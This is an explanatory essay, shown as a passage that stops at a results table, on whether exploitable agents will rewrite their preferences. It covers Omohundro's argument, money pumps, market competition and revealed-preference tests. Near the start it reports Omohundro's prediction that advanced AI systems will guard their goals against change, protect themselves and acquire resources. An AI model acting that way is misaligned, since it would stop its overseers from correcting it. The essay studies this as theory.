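# Will an exploitable agent repair its own preferences? From money pumps to self-modification

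## What is the argument that an exploitable agent will rewrite its preferences?

Decision theory studies how agents, meaning anything that picks between options, should choose and how they do choose. Its standard model is the expected-utility maximizer, an agent that chooses as if it gave each outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. People often depart from this model, and some departures can lead them to willingly accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free.

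Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, thought that advanced machines would not stay exploitable for long. His paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on a single architecture, the rational agent of microeconomics. He expected a program that could inspect and rewrite itself to find and remove the flaws in its own preferences. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) builds on this prediction to conclude that almost all such systems will guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

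### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

An agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if it would choose A when offered only those two. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adopts this behavioural reading for artificial systems because the aim is to predict what they do, whatever goes on inside them. Similarly, A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between A and B, and A ≿ B means that it likes A at least as much as B.

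An option can have an uncertain outcome. Leaving an umbrella at home might mean an 80% chance of getting wet and a 20% chance of staying dry, and an agent can rank that gamble against others. A sure thing is a gamble with one possible outcome. The expected utility axioms are four conditions on how an agent ranks gambles, and an agent that meets all four has coherent preferences. The examples below come from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms.

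- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. A person who cannot compare an apple with an orange breaks this axiom. Such a gap differs from indifference. If the person were indifferent, knocking a cent off the price of the apple would settle the matter, whereas a person with a gap may stay just as stuck.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and likes the sweeter cup. Someone who cares only about taste is then indifferent at each small step and has a preference across the two steps together.
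- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, breaks this axiom by refusing every risk of death, however tiny, for the sake of the second bar.

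The Independence example is known as the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. In each pair, the two options differ only in an 11% slice of the probability, where one gives $1 million and the other gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% pays the same under both options: $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Anyone who chooses the $1 million in one pair and the gamble in the other therefore goes against any preference they have between the two in one of the pairs.

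What the axioms buy is a representation theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic version in 1944 for gambles with known odds, and later authors extended it to cases such as horse races, where each agent has to supply its own probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

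where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under gamble X and the sum runs over all outcomes. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary bet. A fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. The theorem replaces pounds with utilities, since money is not all that an agent may care about.

The theorem is only about behaviour. It says that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. As Bales points out, an agent can choose this way without storing a utility function or calculating expected utility. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent that violates the conditions will lose anything, only that expected utility maximization doesn't describe its choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has objected that no theorem of this family links the conditions to losses.

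### The dean's three contracts

Money-pump arguments are meant to make that link. The oldest example comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and Gustafsson retells it as a scene in a dean's office.

A candidate has been offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also offer B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares about both rank and pay. When two contracts differ by only $500, the candidate prefers the higher rank, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But A and C differ by $1,000, and here the candidate prefers the higher pay, so C ≻ A. The preferences form a cycle, although each is easy to understand on its own.

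The dean offers to exchange the candidate's contract A for contract C for $20, and the candidate accepts. The dean then offers B, which carries more prestige than C but pays slightly less, and the candidate pays another $20 to switch. The candidate prefers A to B for the same reason, and pays a third $20 to switch back to A. The candidate now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean offers C again.

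Gustafsson argues that the candidate can't escape by never paying, because a strict preference comes with a margin. If the candidate strictly prefers C to A, they will still prefer C after giving up some small enough sum, perhaps a single cent. The payment need not be money, so long as the candidate cares about what they give up. The story also depends on the candidate weighing each offer as if it were the last. Someone who knew the dean's whole routine in advance might choose differently.

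An agent has a vulnerability if its preferences would give it a sure loss, by its own standards, in some possible series of choices. Exploitation happens when the agent faces such a series and suffers the loss. The candidate already had the vulnerability on entering the office, and would have had it even if the dean had been honest.

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit with a money pump. Gustafsson also constructs money pumps against violations of Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, though some rely on extra assumptions about what a rational agent would do. He finds only something close to a money pump for violations of Continuity. The person with the candy bars would pay the same fixed price to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, a one-in-a-billion risk, and so on without end, but never suffers a guaranteed loss.

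By the representation theorem, an agent that does not choose as if maximizing expected utility must violate at least one axiom. If every violation exposes the agent to a money pump, then every agent other than an expected-utility maximizer is exploitable. Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to show that certain preferences are irrational. That does not imply that an agent will change them, since a person can be irrational for life. Omohundro went further and predicted that an exploitable agent will rewrite its preferences.

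### Omohundro's argument

The prediction is about self-improving systems, which Omohundro described in a November 2007 talk as systems that have a model of their own program, programming language, hardware and reasoning logic, and can change any of them. He expected every sufficiently advanced goal-directed AI to become one, because improving itself would make all its later actions more effective.

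Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that an AI system's improvements to itself should lead towards expected utility because departing from it wastes resources. He thought this a much stronger argument than that of the classical theorists, who began with axioms and asked the reader to accept them as rational. He doubted that their approach would work for machines, because an AI system with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey anybody's list of axioms. He therefore rebuilt the theory around vulnerabilities, which he described as whatever "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". He had physical resources in mind: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work).

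His main example is a traveller in the San Francisco Bay Area who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The traveller drives round and round, using up fuel and time. The structure is the same as that of the three contracts, except that nobody collects $60 from the traveller. Omohundro's agent can lose fuel and time just by driving, so his argument does not strictly require an adversary.

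Gambles call for a separate argument, which Omohundro set out in an appendix to the 2007 paper. According to Smith's (2008) summary in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, an agent is at risk if it prices a lottery differently from the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. Suppose an agent values one prize at $100, another at nothing, and a coin toss between the two at $60. A bookie sells it the toss for $58, flips the coin, and buys back whichever prize came up, for $101 or for $1. The agent is glad to make each trade. The bookie receives $58 and pays back $51 on average, so he gains an average of $7 a round.

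The bookie's trap is weaker than the dean's. The dean makes $60 on every circuit, while the bookie loses $43 whenever the better prize comes up, and his profit becomes close to certain only over many rounds. The argument also assumes that the agent has a price for each prize, and Smith notes that it relies in general on agents being willing to pay to reach states they like better.

The argument so far shows at most that incoherent agents have something to lose. To argue that they will repair themselves, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, contrasted self-improvement with two older forces that also punish bad choices, natural selection and markets. He described a bird that took its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored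 them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. But natural selection works only on situations that arise. Markets have the same limit. Traders and rival species have an incentive to look for a flaw and profit from it, but the pressure to correct the flaw lasts only while they are exploiting it. Flaws that nobody exploits can survive indefinitely. Omohundro used this to explain why people are quite rational in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and much less so elsewhere.

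On this view, by contrast, a system that examines its own structure can correct a flaw before anything has gone wrong. It will consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including those that no one is exploiting, and it will have an incentive to eliminate every irrationality in itself "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The prediction is therefore conditional, because the system weighs the resources a repair would take against the benefit of making it.

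In the November 2007 talk, Omohundro said that an agent has to weigh what it would give up by changing itself against the chances of the change turning out well or badly. He said his paper showed that an agent gives up little by using an explicit utility function instead of some other representation. One benefit is that a utility function rules out cyclic preferences, because if u(A) is greater than u(B), and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(C) cannot be greater than u(A). A candidate who scored the three contracts and always took the one with the highest score would have no cycle for the dean to exploit.

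The theorem also requires Completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Omohundro thought this reasonable because the system may one day have to choose between any two of them.

His March 2008 lecture gives another motive for making goals explicit. Designers may leave a system's goals buried in its code. If the system can foresee that later versions of itself will also make modifications, it has a reason to state its present goals clearly, so that those modifications continue to serve them. This could lead an agent to write down a utility function even if it had never lost money. But this is a separate argument, and it does not show that avoidable losses would be enough to cause the change.

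### The inference in six steps

Bales later recast Omohundro's argument as a set of premises about whether advanced AI will be exploitable. Omohundro's version describes six steps that an agent goes through over time, and the agent can stop after any of the first five.

1. Vulnerability. The agent's preferences break an axiom, and some possible series of choices would therefore leave it with a sure loss. This needs the premise that every kind of breach, and not just a cycle, makes such a series possible.

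2. Exploitation, or the expectation of it. Somebody makes the offers, or the agent thinks it likely enough that somebody will. Expectation suffices for Omohundro, whose self-improving system acts on threats that have not yet appeared. The premise is that the agent's surroundings contain, or might come to contain, a situation that fits its particular flaw, and that the agent would go along with the trades when they came.

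3. Detection. The agent recognizes its own preferences as the source of the loss. Being $60 short is not the same as knowing why, and the candidate could leave the office blaming the dean's greed. Here the premise is that the agent has a usable record of its choices, or a good enough model of itself, and can find the inconsistency in it.

4. A decision to repair. The agent concludes that a lasting change to its preferences is better than the alternatives. These include putting up with a loss now and then, and adopting a house rule such as never buying back a contract it has traded away. Omohundro's claim about low cost does its work at this point, as does his proviso about expense. There is a less obvious premise as well: an agent whose preferences run in a circle has to use those same preferences to judge which change would be an improvement.

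5. The ability to repair. The agent can alter the preferences themselves, make the alteration last, and avoid damaging its other goals along the way. Omohundro remarked that people cannot change themselves at will in this fashion. The premise is that a self-improving machine can, which means that it must have access to whatever produces its preferences and understand it well enough to predict the result of an edit.

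6. Coherence as the end state. A single repair may remove a single flaw. If the candidate stops preferring C to A, the dean's routine no longer works, but the same person may still choose inconsistently between chances of $1 million and $5 million. The premise is that repairs continue, that they do not create new vulnerabilities as fast as they remove old ones, and that they come to an end only when all four axioms hold. If so, the representation theorem applies, and the agent now chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

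## When does an inconsistent preference lead to an actual loss?

Cyclic preferences make the candidate vulnerable to losses, but the candidate loses nothing while nobody is offering contracts. Whether a loss ever occurs depends on how the candidate chooses when more offers may follow, and on who makes the offers and why.

### Meeting the dean with and without foresight

The original candidate lost $60 by treating every offer as the last. Gustafsson analyses a slightly simpler routine, in which only the final exchange costs money. The candidate starts with contract A, the full professorship. The dean offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and finally A in exchange for B and a payment of, say, $20. If the candidate refuses an offer, the meeting ends. A− stands for contract A with the candidate $20 poorer. The candidate still prefers A− to B, and prefers C to A− as well as to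 A.

Myopic choice means judging each offer as if it were the only choice the agent would ever make. A myopic candidate accepts all three exchanges and leaves with A−, having paid for a contract they could have kept for free.

A naive agent looks further ahead. It considers every result it could reach, picks one worth having, and starts on the plan that leads there, without asking whether it will later want to abandon the plan. Cyclic preferences make it hard to pick a result, because for each of A, A−, B and C there is another the candidate prefers. One rule that still gives an answer eliminates an option X only if some other option is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. This rule eliminates A−, because of A, and leaves A, B and C. So the naive candidate may decide to make two exchanges and stop at B. But by the third offer, A is no longer available for free. The candidate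 can only keep B or pay and end up with A−, and chooses to pay. A naive candidate who had picked A or C might have avoided the loss, but only by luck.

Sophisticated choice, also called backward induction, starts from the last offer. The candidate predicts that if they hold B when the third offer comes, they will pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, and refusing it leaves them with C, which they prefer, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer then leads to C, and refusing it leaves them with A. They accept the first offer, refuse the second, and leave as an assistant professor on $6,000. They have paid the dean nothing, and he has agreed to an extra $1,000 a year in salary. Under his original charge of $20 an exchange, the candidate would reason the same way and stop after one payment, with a contract they preferred to the one they came in with.

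The candidate still has cyclic preferences but avoids a loss because they know the dean's schedule. A candidate who believed the second offer was the last would take B and then receive a third offer.

For a time many philosophers thought that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences from the money pump. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, calls this the modern view and admits that he had argued for it himself in 1995. Two years later he found a pump that works on agents who reason backward.

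### Pumps that catch an agent who reasons backward

The standard routine is weak because a refusal ends it. Rabinowicz's exploiter persists after a refusal. In Gustafsson's version, the dean makes three offers in all, and whenever the candidate refuses an exchange, the dean uses his next offer to repeat it.

The candidate will accept the third offer whatever they hold by then, because the exchange is always for something they prefer. At the second offer, a candidate who accepted the first holds C. They will end with A− if they accept and B if they refuse, so they accept. A candidate who refused the first offer still holds A. They will end with B if they accept and C if they refuse, so they also accept. The first offer is therefore a choice between ending with A− and ending with B. The candidate prefers A−, so they accept all three offers and pay to return to A, even though they foresaw every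 step.

This reasoning relies on a prediction about what the candidate would do after refusing the first exchange, but it also implies that refusing would be a mistake. The candidate might reasonably expect one mistake to be followed by another, in which case refusing could become sensible and the pump would then fail. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solved this problem with a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the meeting. Gustafsson's book calls it the Upfront Money Pump. In the dean's office it would run as follows, with the candidate keeping contract A unless they accept an exchange.

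| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20, keep A, and the meeting ends | A− | The dean makes offer 2 | Accept, because refusing leads to B and they prefer A− |
| 2. Exchange A for B | B | The dean makes offer 3 | Accept, because refusing leads to C and they prefer B |
| 3. Exchange A for C | C | They keep A | Accept, because they prefer C |

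The last column is worked out from the bottom row upward. The candidate pays $20 at once to keep the contract they already had. They could have kept it for nothing by refusing three times, but they know they would not.

The argument no longer requires the candidate to trust themselves after a mistake. Suppose they reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. They would then take C. But they could have predicted this at the second offer, when they could have taken B, which is better than C. Refusing B was therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So they can reach the third offer only by choosing irrationally, and a rational candidate would take B at the second. The same reasoning shows that refusing the first offer is also a mistake.

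The argument still assumes that the candidate knows all the offers in advance. At each point they must care only about the results they can still reach, which rules out sticking to an earlier resolution for its own sake. They must be rational, and expect to stay rational as long as they have made no mistakes. Their preferences must also stay fixed from the first offer to the last. This last assumption matters for Omohundro's prediction, because an agent that repaired its preferences between offers would avoid the loss. Gustafsson thinks his argument still succeeds if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid the loss.

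The candidate might also object to being exploited. Suppose they see "A for $20, when I could have had it for free" as worse than both plain A− and B. They then refuse the first offer, and the pump fails even though A, B and C still form a cycle. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to distinguish between outcomes in this way, and that if agents could redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices would ever count as inconsistent. That reply is reasonable in a theory of rationality, but it doesn't help much with predicting what an agent will do, since an agent that dislikes being exploited will keep its $20 whether or not the dislike is rational. Bales worries more generally that results about exploitability may rest on assumptions that hold for ideally rational agents but not for advanced AI, although he finds it plausible that the main results carry over.

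An agent that pays the $20 in the Upfront Money Pump is making the right choice given what it will do later, and it can see that its own later choices stop it from keeping A for free. A myopic agent that has gone round the circle has no comparable insight. Foresight therefore prevents some losses, and when it fails to, it at least lets the agent identify the cause.

Gustafsson shows how to lengthen the upfront pump until the candidate rationally pays more than $1,000,000, provided the candidate's preferences among the contracts would stay the same if each paid a penny more.

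### What an exploiter needs

The dean needs to know the candidate's preferences. In Gustafsson's story he has heard about them from "a little birdie", and without that information he could easily make his offers in the wrong order. If he began by offering B in exchange for A, the candidate would decline. An exploiter facing an unfamiliar agent would first have to discover the cycle, perhaps by making some offers that the agent declines.

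The dean must also be able to supply the goods, which in the original routine means three contracts that he is free to issue. The upfront pump is easier to run because only the $20 changes hands, but the candidate pays only if they believe that the other two offers would follow. A bluff would work equally well if the candidate believed it. Gustafsson excludes cases in which the exploiter knows something that the agent does not, because losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality. Such opponents are common in practice and do profit, but coherent agents lose to them too, so such a loss is poor evidence that the agent's preferences are at fault.

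The exploiter may also need to be persistent. Rabinowicz's pump works only if the exploiter is prepared to come back after each refusal. He points out that a bookie needs the same persistence in a related betting trap, aimed at people whose present beliefs don't fit their expectations about their future beliefs.

Finally, the exploiter has to gain from the scheme, and the sophisticated candidate who left with contract C shows how a scheme can backfire. The Three-Way Money Pump has a similar defect. It gives an agent with cyclic preferences a choice among three branches, each of which ends with the agent paying for something it could have had for free. But the exploiter cannot predict which of the three goods the agent will end up with, and may have to give up a valuable one to collect a small fee. The agent may even finish with something it prefers to what it started with. Gustafsson concludes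 that the scheme does not work as exploitation.

His argument holds for a fee of any size, because paying anything for what one could have kept for free is enough to reveal the flaw. But the size matters to an exploiter with costs to cover, and to an agent deciding whether the losses are frequent and large enough to justify repairing its preferences.

### Losses that nobody profits from

Omohundro's traveller, who always prefers the next city on the loop from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back, can waste fuel even if none of the conditions above hold. Nobody has to keep offering the trip either, since a traveller who decides to stay at home one day can still drive the loop the next.

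Foresight may therefore not help. Suppose the traveller starts in Palo Alto and has three days. Each day they can stay put or drive to the next city round the loop, and they care about where they are on the third evening and, slightly, about fuel. This case has the same structure as that of the dean who repeats his offers. On the third day they will drive on from wherever they are. If they drove to San Francisco on the first day, then staying there on the second leads to Berkeley and driving leads to Palo Alto. They prefer Palo Alto, so they drive. If they stayed at home on the first day, driving on the second leads to Berkeley and staying leads to San Francisco, so again they drive. On the first day, therefore, driving means finishing in Palo Alto and staying means finishing in Berkeley. The traveller drives on all three days and arrives home with less fuel.

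The example is partly contrived. A traveller who enjoyed the scenery would have lost nothing, and one who could drive directly to either of the other two cities would face a different problem. Still, it shows that an option that stays open can defeat foresight, just as a persistent adversary can.

Rabinowicz discusses a more familiar case, in which a walker takes a short cut across a beautiful lawn. Each crossing saves a little time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always looks better than stopping. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and the walker would then rather have walked round every time. This too is a preference cycle, because one crossing is better than none, two are better than one, and so on up to some large number that is worse than none. If the walker then pays to have the lawn relaid, they have the same lawn as at the start and less money.

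Gustafsson is wary of treating every such outcome as a sign of irrationality. He argues that in some cases with infinitely many trades, clearly rational preferences can also leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. He has a separate worry about cases where the agent gives an exploiter something for nothing. Omohundro's argument does not depend on this distinction.

### When competition protects the agent

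Exploiters who can make money from an inconsistent agent have a reason to compete for its business. Laibson's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, start with someone who mistakenly believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. If many shops sell apples, the mistake costs them nothing, because they pay the same price as everyone else. But they could lose a fortune if they believe that only one farm's apples will work and the farmer knows it.

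His main example involves a different kind of inconsistency from the dean's. An agent consumes some good on three days, in amounts c₁, c₂ and c₃. On day 1 it values the whole stream at

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

and on day 2 it values what remains at

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

(The logarithm, ln, means that each extra unit on a given day adds less than the one before.) These preferences contain no cycle on any single day, but they conflict between days. On day 1 the agent gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but when day 2 arrives it gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3, a change that a naive agent does not anticipate.

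The agent starts with three units for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3. Laibson compares what happens when it faces a single arbitrageur, who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when arbitrageurs compete.

| Units for days 1, 2 and 3 | Single arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
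| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1 the agent wants to even out its consumption over the last two days. The single arbitrageur offers this trade at a price that leaves the agent no better off by its current valuation, and keeps the difference. On day 2 the agent wants to shift consumption forward again, and the arbitrageur profits again. The agent ends up with less on every day than it started with, and loses about a third of a unit in total. Economists call such a series of trades a Dutch book. With competing arbitrageurs, the agent changes its mind in the same way, but it trades at fair prices and ends up with exactly what it had at the start.

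A sophisticated agent is safe even from the monopolist in this example. The agent knows what its day-2 self will do with any stream it is given, so the monopolist can do no better than offer the agent the three, two and one units it already has.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved the general result that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they began with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The proof assumes time-separable preferences, which roughly means that the value of a stream is the sum of its values at each date, as in the formulas above. No such sum can represent a cycle at a single moment, so the theorem does not cover the dean's candidate, although the intuition that rival exploiters bid down each other's profits might well carry over. The result also depends on trading being cheap.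 An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books become plausible, but only for agents who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

### When competition does not protect it

Even without a Dutch book, an agent can trade its way to an outcome that it likes less, at every stage, than not trading. Laibson instead starts the same agent with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. In a competitive market it ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six units, so no one has taken any from the agent, but by its valuations on all three days it would have been better off without the market. This happens even if the agent is sophisticated. On day 1 it knows that its day-2 self will take units from day 3 whatever it does, so it takes more for itself first. It could avoid the loss if it could sign a contract on day 1 that no later trader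 could undo.

Competition can also fail when customers overlook part of the price. Laibson describes a model of banking that he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers do not foresee $60 in extra fees, and the other half avoid them with $10 worth of effort. The fees bring in an average of $30 per customer, so competition pushes the opening price down to $70. The unwary customers then pay $130 in total, while the wary ones pay $70 plus their effort. If a rival charges $100 with no hidden fees and explains the other banks' fees to everybody, the customers it educates do better by staying with their current bank and avoiding the fees, which costs them only $80 in total. The rival gains nothing by educating them, so the fees persist even though no bank makes an excess profit.

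Laibson cites some field evidence that people overlook such charges. In 80 auctions that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran on eBay, sales with free shipping brought in $7.54, and sales with a $3.99 shipping fee brought in $10.14, including the fee. Buyers who compared total prices would have paid about the same in both.

The unwary bank customers are mistaken about fees, but their preferences may be coherent. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, also studied a faulty way of deciding. Their agents choose whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at one person who has already bought it, and buy if that person's experience was good. One buyer's experience is weak evidence about the odds, so a trader can profit by selling such agents a bad lottery. Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that this exploitation can take place within a market over time, as speculative trade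 in an asset with no intrinsic value.

Whether competition is harmless also depends on the standard used to judge it. In *The opportunity criterion*, the economist Robert Sugden modelled rational arbitrageurs who compete to profit from consumers with unstable or incoherent preferences, and concluded that money pumps in such an economy are benign overall. His standard was whether the market gives people the opportunities they should have, and he deliberately avoided assuming coherent preferences by which to judge the results, so an agent that cares about the outcome could still regret its trades.

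Some agents with inconsistent preferences cannot be money-pumped. In *On Money Pumps* (2001), Sugden and Robin Cubitt formally defined invulnerability to money pumps, along with a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which concerns taking advantage of available gains. They showed that behaviour can meet both and still satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to ensure that choices follow a single ranking. Pressure from exploiters alone would therefore not force every agent to become coherent.

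An agent can thus be inconsistent for a long time without suffering a loss that would prompt it to examine itself. The inconsistency may still affect what it buys and when. Laibson and Yariv found that non-standard preferences lead to different patterns of trade in a competitive market even though nobody is exploited, and they extended a standard revealed preference test to choices made over time to detect the difference. To find the flaw, such an agent would have to examine its record of choices.

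## Can an agent find an inconsistency in its own record of choices?

An agent can start checking itself with its choice record, a list of the options it had on each occasion and the one it took. Economists developed the revealed preference test to find out whether shoppers behave as economic theory assumes. The test checks whether one stable ranking could have produced the choices in a record. It needs no access to whatever produces the choices, so a machine could run it on a log of its own past behaviour.

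### Arrows, chains and cycles

Suppose the dean's candidate has chosen contract A over B, then B over C, then C over A. To run the test, the candidate draws an arrow from each chosen contract to the one they turned down: A → B, B → C and C → A. The arrows lead from A to B to C and back to A. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the record is inconsistent. If the third choice had been A over C, the record would have fitted the ranking A, B, C.

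A choice from a longer menu gives one arrow for every rejected option. When a shopper buys a basket of goods, the rejected options are all the other baskets they could have afforded. There may be infinitely many of these, but only the ones the shopper bought at some other time have arrows leading out of them and can be part of a cycle, so it is enough to compare the purchases with one another. Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, draw the result as a graph with one point per purchase. Leaving ties aside, the shopper is consistent if the graph has no cycle.

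Let x₁ be the first basket the agent bought and p₁ the prices at the time, so that it paid p₁·x₁. An arrow runs from x₁ to x₂ if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, meaning that x₂ would have cost no more. The arrow is strict if x₂ would have cost less. This distinction allows for ties, since two baskets at the same price might be equally good. An agent that passes over a cheaper basket, however, could have bought it and had money left for something extra. If the agent always wants more, it must like the basket it chose better.

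Two conditions use these arrows:

- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if there is an arrow from one basket to another, there is no strict arrow straight back.
- The generalized axiom of revealed preference: if a chain of arrows, however long, leads from one basket to another, there is no strict arrow back to the start.

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) gives this version of a theorem Sidney Afriat proved in 1967: a finite record of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits it. A function fits the record if it scores each basket the agent bought at least as high as any other basket the agent could have afforded. "Strictly increasing" means that more is always better. Some such condition is needed because a function that gave every basket the same score would fit any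 record.

With two goods, the weak and generalized axioms are equivalent. With three or more, an agent's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a longer cycle. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses this difference to tell which of the expected utility axioms a person has broken. If a record fails the weak axiom, no complete preference could have produced it. If it passes the weak axiom but fails the generalized one, a complete preference could have produced it, but not one that is also transitive. An agent could use the same comparison to get a first idea of what is wrong with its own preferences.

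The test is fast even though 26 purchases allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. *Warshall's algorithm* (Kása, 2019) surveys the standard method of that name, which finds which purchases are linked by a chain without listing the chains. The method takes each purchase in turn as a possible intermediate step. Wherever one arrow leads into that purchase and another leads out, it adds a direct arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. After one pass for each purchase, any two purchases linked by a chain are also linked by a direct arrow, so the agent only has to look for a strict arrow pointing the other way. For 26 purchases this takes about 26³, or 17,576, small steps. The test is tractable, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem's description. Finding a cycle is much easier than finding the smallest correction that would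 remove all of them, which can be computationally hard.

### Putting a price on a cycle

Suppose an agent buys only two goods. When the first costs 2 and the second costs 1, it buys four units of the first and two of the second, written (4, 2). When the prices are swapped, it buys (2, 4).

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
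| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Each time, the agent paid 10 for one basket when it could have had the other for 8. Each basket is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the record violates even the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent had bought each basket on the other occasion, it would have ended up with the same goods for 16 instead of 20.

A trader could have collected the difference by buying each basket when it was cheap and selling it to the agent when it was dear. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used this trader's profit to measure how serious an inconsistency is. Their money pump index divides the profit by what the agent spent:

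[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.2.

For a longer cycle, the index adds up the savings from each step and divides the sum by the total spending in the cycle. Because the trader is imaginary, the index measures vulnerability to exploitation rather than actual exploitation.

Echenique and his colleagues applied the index to supermarket scanner data on food purchases by 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest. The purchases were made at four stores between June 1991 and June 1993. The researchers combined package sizes of the same brand and, to reduce the effect of stockpiling, added up purchases over four-week periods. This gave 26 baskets per household. Because there were so many possible cycles, they searched only for those of two, three or four baskets.

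Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of the 494 households violated the generalized axiom, and all but one of these also violated the weak axiom. But the typical violator had only two conflicting pairs of baskets out of a possible 325. The money pump index averaged about 6% of spending, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. They concluded that most violations were small. For an agent deciding whether to repair its preferences, the 6% figure may overstate the loss, because it is an average over the conflicting baskets only, not a share of everything the household spent.

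An average over cycles can also rise when a shopper becomes more consistent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah show this in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) with a record of three purchases. The record contains four violations worth 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the average is 1.5. A slight change to one purchase removes the two smaller violations, and the average rises to 2. Lanier and colleagues propose instead measuring the most that a trader could extract from the whole record without losing money in any round. This measure is 2 in both cases, and it is closer to what an agent would want to know about itself. It can also be computed efficiently, whereas Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in a comment on the household study that the average is computationally hard.

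### Flaws and slips

A shopper with a stable ranking can fail the test by picking up the wrong packet, or because the data contain the wrong price. In the household study, about 14% of purchases were not made at the shelf price, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues therefore tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. When they assumed errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not rule out rational behaviour for any household. They could rule it out in about 5% of cases only after reducing the assumed errors to a fifth of that size.

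This result is weaker than it may seem, because the test presumes that the household is rational and is built so that it rejects this too rarely. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the presumption and treat the shopper as choosing at random until the record shows otherwise. They keep the prices and budget for each occasion, shuffle the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods across occasions, and calculate how consistent each shuffled record is. If the real record is more consistent than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that the shopper is at least roughly maximizing something.

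In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using two years of each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. The same people also took part in an experiment in which they divided 100 tokens between two accounts, 22 times at different exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely.

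| | Supermarket | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People with no violations | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Average consistency score | 0.946 | 0.941 |
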